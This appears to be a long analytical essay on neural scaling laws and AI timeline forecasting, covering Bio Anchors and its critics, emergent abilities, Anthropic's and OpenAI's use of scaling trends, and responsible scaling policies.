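Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the approach was unsound. In December 2021 he published a long critique subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, had already made forecasts from the brain's computing power and been wrong. Yudkowsky mainly argued that the compute needed for a task depends on the method, and nobody knows which method will produce transformative AI. The brain is an example of only one. A new method might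 cut the requirement by an amount nobody could predict from trends in algorithmic progress, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could in 1920.

According to Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own comparison. Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not to train it. Yudkowsky placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which a mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to lower AI's requirement from the evolution end of this range towards the childhood end, so he thought transformative AI would arrive before Cotra's median.

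Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model. She had not claimed they would build it that way, and had allowed for cheaper routes.

This answers the objection that the method depends on a particular path, but not Yudkowsky's claim that the resulting date tells us little, because if routes that need less compute are likely, the date of the one that needs more is mostly irrelevant. The next few years, though, went closer to the way Cotra had assumed. Developers kept scaling up Transformers and got steadily better models, and no new method made the older trends useless.

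### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the framework and drew shorter timelines from it. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the report, he compared it to a real climate model and other forecasts to extending a temperature chart. He thought people should adjust the report's inputs rather than average its result with other forecasts. For example, someone who believes that data is the real constraint can raise the compute requirement and make it fall more slowly.

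Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the estimate of how much compute was required. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked readers to imagine that developers in 2020 had suddenly had a trillion times as much compute (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A trillion times GPT-3's compute is about $3 \times 10^{35}$ operations, close to the middle of Cotra's distribution. He described projects this would make possible, such as a language model scaled up well past the size of the brain, an agent trained on a huge library of games, and an artificial evolution of minds. He thought it very likely that at least one of them would produce transformative AI.

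If that is right, much less than half the probability can lie above $3 \times 10^{35}$. There is no reason to put all the rest close to that figure, so a good share must fall within the first six orders of magnitude, which developers could reach far sooner.

The argument is useful because it gets people to picture specific projects at a level of compute that, under Cotra's weights, has about even odds of being enough. Its weakness is that people can easily imagine a project succeeding whether or not it would. Data and training environments could be the harder problem, and more compute doesn't automatically supply them. Kokotajlo answered that Cotra had already accounted for this by reserving 10 percent probability for the case in which every anchor is too low. Whether 10 percent is enough is also a matter of judgement, so the disagreement is still about how to weight the anchors.

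### Can a fitted law stretch that far?

The neural network anchors take a relation measured on models with up to a few billion parameters and extend it to a model with 300 trillion. Hilton and colleagues warned that this makes the forecast particularly sensitive to the exponent. In their own experiments, the best model size grew with compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the game. In Cotra's terms, $\alpha$ would be anywhere from 1.5 down to 0.25. If model size increased 100,000-fold, compute would grow nearly 2 million times more with the highest $\alpha$ than with the lowest. Hilton and colleagues did not think their exponents were precise, and suggested that careful measurement might give an exponent near 0.5 in every domain, which would put $\alpha$ near 1.

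The 2022 correction was a concrete example of such an exponent being wrong. In a comment on Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), Jacob Cannell said the correction's main lesson was to trust scaling laws less. He pointed out that the brain learns from far less data than these laws require, so they cannot describe learning in general.

Other commentators used the same mismatch to question the parameter count. By the 2022 rule, a network with 300 trillion parameters should train on about 6 quadrillion tokens, but a person becomes an adult in less than a billion seconds. Compared with an efficiently trained network, the brain therefore looks far too large for the experience it gets. Evolution may have favored this because a longer childhood is a disadvantage for an animal, while a developer can often add data as easily as parameters. If so, a much smaller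 network trained on much more data might do what a brain does, and the parameter count in Cotra's anchor is too high. The counterargument is that the brain may learn in a better way, in which case scaling laws for neural networks can't show what size the brain should be.

### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report but still found it more informative than any other forecast. In a 2021 post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that training one giant model by brute force is an unusually wasteful way to build transformative AI. The year in which it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, because anyone who finds a better way will get there earlier. A sceptic who rejects every anchor except evolution still has to explain why repeating all of evolution's computation would not be enough.

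The evolution anchor is a weaker upper limit than it seems, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could be larger. Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running its environment, but she was not confident. The limit also assumes that suitable data and environments exist. The argument therefore makes very late dates less likely without ruling them out, and it gives no reason to expect a date close to the limit.

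### What the 2022 correction did to the forecast

After Hoffmann and colleagues published their correction, nostalgebraist posted a link to it on LessWrong, and Jacob Hilton calculated its effect on Bio Anchors. He found that raising $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1 increases the compute needed for a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones tenfold, which delays the forecast by a few years.

Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since a discovery that saves compute ought to bring transformative AI closer. nostalgebraist agreed that it would in the real world, but explained why Cotra's model forecasts a later date. Cotra fixed the number of parameters in advance, based on the brain. Her model is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", and does not account for improvements in smaller models in the meantime.

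One forecaster then changed both the exponent and the amount of data in a copy of Cotra's model to match the 2022 results. The median compute for the neural network anchors rose about 300-fold, which would delay the forecast by roughly a decade by the calculation above. Much of that increase came from the copy's low starting figure for data. With $K = 1{,}700$, the same change raises the compute only about ninefold.

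### Why 2050 now looks late

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could greatly speed up AI research instead of AI that could do nearly any job. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems speeding up their own development, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

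Scott Alexander returned to the subject in early 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then, he wrote, most serious forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought Cotra had got the difficult parts right, including the growth in spending and the importance of compute, and that her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better methods would make compute about 30 percent more effective each year, but the figure was about 200 percent according to later data from Epoch AI. Because of this and smaller errors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. With the measured rates, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

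Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on OpenAI's 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match an old model had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years for her forecast, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks the study was misleading, because matching an old image classifier is an easy target and progress is faster on hard ones.

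In the worked example above, this input matters more than the scaling exponent. Using the study's 16 months unchanged moves the date from 2049 to about 2040. Using threefold progress a year moves it to about 2032, though that is slightly too early because spending would not yet have reached its limit. Correcting only the exponent moves the date four years later, which would have made the forecast worse, so the error in the exponent can't explain why the forecast was late.

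The scaling laws contributed indirectly, because the 2022 correction to them was also algorithmic progress. A forecaster who used the correction only to update $\alpha$ would have raised the estimate of training compute without counting the gain in training efficiency.

Some critics had noticed that the report's treatment of algorithmic progress was weak. Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that the forecast amounted to assuming that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and falling hardware prices have mattered less than he expected. But he also noted that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that treating such inputs as single values made the model overconfident. His own version of the model gave a median date of 2036.

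Alexander is less convincing on horizon length. He points out that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor. But the length of task a trained model can handle is different from the amount of experience it needs per training sample. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting one token at a time. If they can then work for hours with comparatively little training on long tasks, that supports Cotra's suggestion that skills carry over from short horizons to long ones.

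No AI has yet made the economy grow ten times faster, so nobody can fully judge the forecast. Nobody knows how large a model that does this will be, either, if one ever does. Cotra's estimate of 300 trillion parameters could prove far too high even if the scaling laws are right, because she based it on the brain.

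## What did safety researchers conclude for their own work?

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, it makes sense for safety work to focus on existing neural network designs. The scaling laws strengthened her case because they suggested that developers could greatly improve a language model by enlarging it. Safety researchers could then study current language models as early versions of dangerous ones, instead of reasoning about machines that did not exist.

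Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, built a research programme on this idea. That December, its staff published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which they used a large language model as a test bed for alignment. Research elsewhere changed more slowly, as Shah had noted in July 2021.

People also disagreed about how much warning the laws would give. Because loss is predictable, planners can estimate what future models will cost and prepare for them, which is roughly how Open Philanthropy used Cotra's forecast. But loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, so a dangerous ability could still appear without warning. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, made the fullest early case that this could happen.

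### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

Ganguli's team compared predicting a language model's performance to predicting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task accounts for a tiny part of what a language model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss falls smoothly.

| Task and models | Smaller models | Larger model |
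|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions, Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The first example is less abrupt than it looks. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily in that range. The scoring also exaggerates the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to 22, 43 and 93 percent accuracy per digit, so tracking single digits would have given early warning of the ability.

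That helps only a forecaster who already knows which ability to track. It also doesn't make the jump harmless, since a model that is right 80 percent of the time is much more useful to someone who needs a correct sum than one that is right 8 percent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues said jumps, in their experience, occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They called this evidence anecdotal and asked for a systematic study.

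### Abilities nobody had looked for

A developer can also miss an ability that improves gradually, because nobody thinks to test for it. The company behind AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found they could steer the game into discussing any subject.

The Anthropic team ran an experiment to make the same point. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. The descriptions were drawn from data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica had found that COMPAS, an algorithm that makes the same prediction, produced inaccurate and racially biased scores. The language models' accuracy rose with size, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 percent, against 66 percent for COMPAS.

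The bias also grew. When the descriptions mentioned race, the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio was 1.5 when the descriptions omitted race, and 1.92 for COMPAS. The model made fewer such errors than COMPAS for both groups. The researchers opposed using language models for this purpose. They chose the task because its obvious harms made it a clear example of how a harmful ability can emerge unnoticed as models grow.

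In another test, the toxicity of the models' writing also rose smoothly with size. A model with lower loss imitates its training text better, including the rude and hateful parts, so there was never a good reason to expect scale alone to make models safer.

### What they proposed

The team thought that the predictable effects of scaling would keep companies building models, since they could estimate what a model would cost and roughly how much better it would be. A scaling law can also give companies a reason not to spend. In one experiment, the typical error of Anthropic's models in predicting people's film ratings fell from 1.06 to 0.94 as the models grew, while the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, so it would not be worth building one for that purpose.

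One of the five proposals from Ganguli and colleagues was for governments to subsidise computing for academics, who could not afford to train the largest models. The largest freely downloadable language models in early 2022 had 6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Training a model like GPT-3 cost perhaps \$1 million to \$10 million, far less than the \$5 billion spent building the Large Hadron Collider. The researchers accepted that more developers could mean more risk, but thought academics would add little to the risk that companies already created.

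They also wanted developers to hire people to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming, and to publish the methods. They thought funders should pay for evaluation tools that search for unknown abilities as well as measure known ones. Companies should experiment with outside oversight, for example by giving board seats to civil society representatives, and governments should monitor what models can do and support independent auditors. Researchers should find out how often abilities improve suddenly and whether anything predicts it, perhaps by reverse-engineering the networks.

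None of the five proposals was to slow down. The researchers assumed that strong commercial incentives would lead companies to build larger models anyway, and their own employer was training them.

### What Anthropic wrote then and remembers now

Five of the ten people who wrote the January 2020 paper are also listed as authors on the 2022 study, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All four people who wrote the 2021 paper on transfer are listed too. According to the contribution statement, Kaplan helped conceive the 2022 study and Amodei helped write it.

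The 2020 paper is about predicting loss and allocating compute, and sets out no strategy for AI safety. Anthropic later connected the scaling laws to safety in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says that several of the company's founders developed the laws in 2019 and that the same team then led the work on GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". A footnote adds that the team also had a safety motive, because AI systems that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with AI that engages with human values.

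The recollection about spending agrees with the GPT-3 paper, which cites the scaling laws. The safety motive is harder to check because it comes from a company's account of its own history, given three years later. It is plausible, since several of the same people turned to alignment experiments on language models in 2021.

Amodei's memories of who came first need more caution. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020, but the 2022 paper he co-wrote credits Hestness and colleagues with noticing the pattern in 2017. He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He remembered that GPT-1 had just come out at the time, but OpenAI released it in June 2018. Either date is well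 before the scaling paper, so Amodei seems to have believed in scale before he had the equations.

### Does safety research need the largest models?

In 2022 the Anthropic team warned that studies of small models might not reveal the harms of large ones. A year later Anthropic gave the need to study large models as a major reason for its existence. It argued that some dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having two AI systems debate before a judge, work only with capable models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be dangerous, the most convincing evidence will have to come from large models.

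The examples of abrupt abilities support part of this, since nobody could have studied how GPT-3 does arithmetic by examining a model that can't do any. But a safety organisation doesn't necessarily have to train such models itself, because it could study other people's. Anthropic answered that access through a paid interface is not enough, because interpretability research and retraining require the model's internals. That argument is weaker now that the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading ones, but it still holds for dangers that appear first in the newest systems.

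Anthropic acknowledged that its safety-minded research might hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on Anthropic's essay, found this unpersuasive. He pointed out that the essay doesn't discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face, or explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

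### Did publishing the laws speed up a race?

Ganguli and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for the view that it did. They wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models, and that many institutions had started building them in response to that predictability. Their timeline lists nine language models of 100 billion to 530 billion parameters that followed GPT-3, from developers in China, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the announcements came close together, starting about a year after GPT-3.

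One critic argued online that researchers who wanted more time for safety work had no reason to show competitors how to make faster progress. Another thought it unethical to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis while few believed it, but accepted that looser versions of it had circulated well before 2019.

The defence rests on that concession. Besides the 2017 results, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula in 2019 that related error to both model size and data, so anyone who wanted to know whether larger networks worked better could already find out. Publication also let outsiders use and check the 2020 results. Cotra weighed the exponents in her forecast, and DeepMind corrected the published rule. Some defenders went further and argued that if people who worry about AI risk stop working at the frontier, the work will be left to people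 who don't worry about it.

The timing suggests that the publication had a modest effect. Rivals announced models of GPT-3's size only after they had seen GPT-3, rather than when the laws appeared, and by one critic's own account, Google's leadership did not treat language models as urgent until ChatGPT. Companies seem to have responded more to working products than to the laws. Any company that did follow the published rule for allocating compute would also have wasted much of it.

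The case against using the laws is stronger than the case against publishing them. OpenAI built GPT-3 partly because of the laws, and GPT-3 prompted the burst of imitations. If the laws sped up the race, they probably did so mostly through the decision to build GPT-3, which OpenAI could have made without publishing anything. Nobody has a sound estimate of how much time was lost. One critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but the guess covers everything OpenAI did, and the critic did not say how to test it.

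Anthropic later became more secretive about such work. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, including research that makes language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up progress. The 2020 paper would probably have fallen under that rule. The company also said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, a reason that is compatible with the earlier account but does not appear in it.

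### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best public test of predictability came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to smaller models, where $C$ is compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the irreducible loss. None of these models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the smallest had used about a ten-billionth, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes. The prediction was very accurate.

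OpenAI then tried to predict something more useful, how often GPT-4 would write a correct program for problems in a test called HumanEval. Its formula was

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where the average is over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithm turns what looks like a jump into a smooth trend. Take a single problem that a small model solves 1 percent of the time. Each time the left-hand side halves, the pass rate rises, first to 10 percent, then to 32 and then to 56. Every step requires the same multiple of compute, but someone who ran each model only once would see failure after failure and then sudden success.

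To use the formula, OpenAI needed problems that even its small models occasionally solved given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's performance on each group, and registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

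This was a success for the 2020 programme, and a much longer extrapolation than most forecasters had attempted, but it covered only two kinds of result, both involving code. OpenAI published no advance forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and its predecessor around the 10th. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, compute and training data secret.

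OpenAI said that accurately forecasting capabilities was important for safety, and hoped that registering forecasts before training would become a common goal. Forecasting works least well for the abilities that most worried Ganguli and colleagues, which small models don't show at all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. A developer who knew the threshold could predict when a model would cross it, but finding the threshold requires training a model that has already crossed it.

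### Deciding when to run safety tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a scaling trend directly. It required full tests for dangerous abilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. A model met this trigger if it did as well on relevant tasks as the last tested model would have with four times the training compute. By the 2020 law, that much extra compute lowers the loss by about 7 percent, so the trigger was meant to catch fairly small improvements.

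The company said that how to calculate Effective Compute was still an open research question. The measure also did not count improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, so the policy separately required full tests once six months' worth of these had accumulated. The company asked staff only for informal forecasts of how a model's results might change before the next round of tests, because the forecasting methods were not reliable enough to support judgements about risk.

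Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. The company wrote that the capability levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Developers can use a scaling trend to decide when to test a model, but they can't use it to determine what the results mean.

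Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already covered. The timing rules set no multiple of compute, so timing now depends on the calendar and the company's judgement rather than on the scaling trend.

The trend still helps detect whether AI is speeding up its own development. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. In 2026 Anthropic looked for such a change in its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks. According to a Mashable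 column reposted by CCStartup, the company reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI when it released Claude Fable 5.

The columnist contrasted this result with Amodei's talk of exponential progress, for which he had cited the January 2020 paper. That paper relates loss to compute, so it can't show how fast AI will improve over time without a separate forecast of how fast compute will grow. Amodei was more careful in November 2024, when he called "scaling laws" a misnomer because they are only "empirical regularities". He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain that they would. Willison (2024) quotes these remarks from a news report.
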